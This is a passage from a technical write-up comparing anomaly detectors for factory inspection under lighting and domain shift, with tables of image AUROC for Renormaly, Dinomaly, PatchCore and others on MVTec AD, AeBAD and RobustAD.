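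*SPARC* also includes two checks relevant to factory use. When defective parts replaced up to three of the eight supposedly good ones, image AUROC still improved on average, although fewer defective parts were enough to harm localization. When the test set excluded all pictures of the calibration parts, the gains shrank but stayed positive for most detectors, so some of the improvement in such experiments may come from testing on the same physical parts used for calibration.

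### Results with zero to four normal images

Cao, Nghiem and colleagues compared Renormaly with GNL, FiCo, INP-Former, *Dinomaly*, PatchCore and RAD, training one model per product. RAD, like PatchCore, stores features of normal patches. The researchers added the shifted normal images to the storage-based detectors' reference and trained the other four detectors on them. They scored every detector on the same remaining images and averaged the results over five random choices of normal images and over all test sets, including the unshifted ones.

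The AeBAD and RobustAD columns give image AUROC with zero, one, two and four shifted normal images. The MVTec AD column has no shift and no extra images.

| Detector | MVTec AD | AeBAD (0 / 1 / 2 / 4) | RobustAD (0 / 1 / 2 / 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 0.991 | 0.711 / 0.719 / 0.722 / 0.731 | 0.708 / 0.786 / 0.821 / 0.848 |
| RAD | 0.996 | 0.745 / 0.748 / 0.752 / 0.760 | 0.739 / 0.805 / 0.856 / 0.887 |
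| GNL | 0.970 | 0.747 / 0.783 / 0.791 / 0.802 | 0.713 / 0.819 / 0.846 / 0.858 |
| FiCo | 0.977 | 0.601 / 0.762 / 0.774 / 0.794 | 0.689 / 0.830 / 0.855 / 0.866 |
| INP-Former | 0.996 | 0.736 / 0.786 / 0.801 / 0.839 | 0.746 / 0.818 / 0.844 / 0.867 |
| *Dinomaly* | 0.997 | 0.795 / 0.830 / 0.845 / 0.873 | 0.734 / 0.809 / 0.850 / 0.885 |
| Renormaly | 0.992 | 0.876 / 0.902 / 0.916 / 0.917 | 0.854 / 0.882 / 0.893 / 0.913 |

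Renormaly has the highest AUROC on both shifted datasets at every number of normal images. On AeBAD, it does slightly better with no normal images than *Dinomaly* does with four. On RobustAD, it does better with two than any other detector does with four. Its lead there shrinks from 10.8 points with no normal images to 2.6 with four, so the choice of detector matters less once a factory can supply a few pictures of good parts.

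Those pictures help more with some products than with others. Four of them raised Renormaly's AUROC from 0.849 to 0.948 on packets and from 0.799 to 0.876 on circuit boards, but only from 0.907 to 0.915 on metal parts.

Much of the lead without normal images comes from the underlying detector rather than the correction. The uncorrected student-teacher detector scores 0.841 on AeBAD and 0.830 on RobustAD, above all six competitors. The correction accounts for 2.4 points of the 10.8-point lead on RobustAD. Image resolution also contributes. Renormaly used 512 by 512 pixel images on RobustAD, and its AUROC without normal images fell from 0.854 to 0.798 at 224 by 224.

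The correction adds less than 5% to the time per image, but it doesn't solve the problem of tiny defects. Cao, Nghiem and colleagues show failures on defects smaller than one of the teacher's 16-by-16-pixel patches. In these cases, ordinary features such as drilled holes can produce as strong a response as the defect, and the correction can weaken the defect's response further.

The paper does not measure how many good parts would raise an alarm at a threshold fixed before the shift, although re-centring should reduce that number. It does report F1 scores, but at the threshold that gives the best result on the labelled test images.

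### How much the teacher matters

Cao, Nghiem and colleagues repeated the experiment with six teachers. The table shows image AUROC before and after the source-only correction, then with one shifted normal image on RobustAD. AugReg and DeiT are vision Transformers pretrained to classify photographs.

| Teacher | AeBAD, before | AeBAD, after | RobustAD, before | RobustAD, after | RobustAD, one normal |
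|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet50 | 0.722 | 0.861 | 0.704 | 0.780 | 0.827 |
| DINOv2 | 0.783 | 0.906 | 0.758 | 0.854 | 0.870 |
| DINOv3 | 0.841 | 0.876 | 0.830 | 0.854 | 0.882 |
| CLIP | 0.755 | 0.822 | 0.549 | 0.571 | 0.651 |
| AugReg | 0.605 | 0.714 | 0.465 | 0.543 | 0.635 |
| DeiT | 0.624 | 0.698 | 0.528 | 0.551 | 0.619 |

The correction helps with every teacher, so it doesn't depend on DINOv3. It helps more with WideResNet50 and DINOv2, adding 8 to 14 points. With WideResNet50 and one normal image, however, FiCo scores slightly higher than Renormaly on RobustAD (0.830 against 0.827) and has higher region overlap (0.857 against 0.773). For someone who already runs a reverse-distillation detector with that teacher, a short round of further training may work as well as correcting the residuals.

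The teacher still makes a large difference after the correction. On RobustAD, the results range from close to chance to 0.854, and this spread is much larger than any single teacher's gain from the correction. Updating the reference therefore can't make up for features that never captured the defect well. An outdated reference could still cause most of the drop in performance under shift, because a poor teacher may be poor under source conditions too.

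The CLIP results also suggest that the nearest-neighbour test may not apply to student-teacher detectors. With CLIP's features, nearest-neighbour detectors recovered a median of 99% of their loss on RobustAD. The student-teacher detector with a CLIP teacher reached only 0.651, but it had one normal image instead of 16, and its accuracy under source conditions isn't reported separately, so the two results are compatible. Still, a student trained to imitate a network may be unable to use information that a nearest-neighbour detector can use from the same network.

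### *Dinomaly* and the ranking on unshifted images

*Dinomaly* has the highest image AUROC in the comparison on MVTec AD, and it is a close relative of reverse distillation. Its encoder is DINOv2, and four changes make it harder for the decoder to copy anomalies:

- The bottleneck uses dropout.
- The decoder uses linear attention. A Transformer computes each position's output as a weighted average over all positions, and ordinary attention can put most of the weight on the position itself, which makes copying easy. Linear attention spreads the weight over the picture.
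- The decoder has to match the sum of several encoder layers rather than each layer separately, which leaves it freer to differ from the encoder on unfamiliar images.
- Positions that the decoder already restores well have only a tenth of their usual influence on training.

With one model for all 15 MVTec AD categories, a version without the four measures against copying, which resembles reverse distillation built from Transformers, had an AUROC of 0.984. Adding all four raised it to 0.996. Ordinary reverse distillation scored 0.946 in the same comparison, so the change of networks seems to contribute more than the four measures. Dropout alone raised the score to 0.991, whereas linear attention or the summed layers alone made almost no difference.

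None of the four changes deals with domain shift, and they might make its effects worse. A decoder that restores a part's usual appearance regardless of its input will leave out a scratch, but it may also restore the old lighting. The encoder's features reflect the new lighting, so a good part would then show a mismatch. The results are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. *Dinomaly*'s AUROC is only 0.734 on RobustAD, and training on four normal images from each condition raises it to 0.885.

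Cao, Nghiem and colleagues conclude that rankings on unshifted images don't hold under a shift. *Dinomaly* scores 0.997 on MVTec AD but 0.795 on AeBAD and 0.734 on RobustAD, while Renormaly is half a percentage point behind on MVTec AD and far ahead on the other two. But the ranking among Renormaly's six competitors is more stable than this suggests. *Dinomaly*, INP-Former and RAD are the top three of the six on both MVTec AD and RobustAD, though in a different order, and *Dinomaly* leads the six on AeBAD.

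The detectors' accuracy carries over from MVTec AD to AeBAD much less well than their ranking does. Part of the 20-point gap between the two datasets is not due to shift, since reverse distillation also scores 16 points lower on AeBAD's unshifted blades than on MVTec AD. MVTec AD also has little room left to separate good detectors, as all seven score within 2.7 points of each other there.
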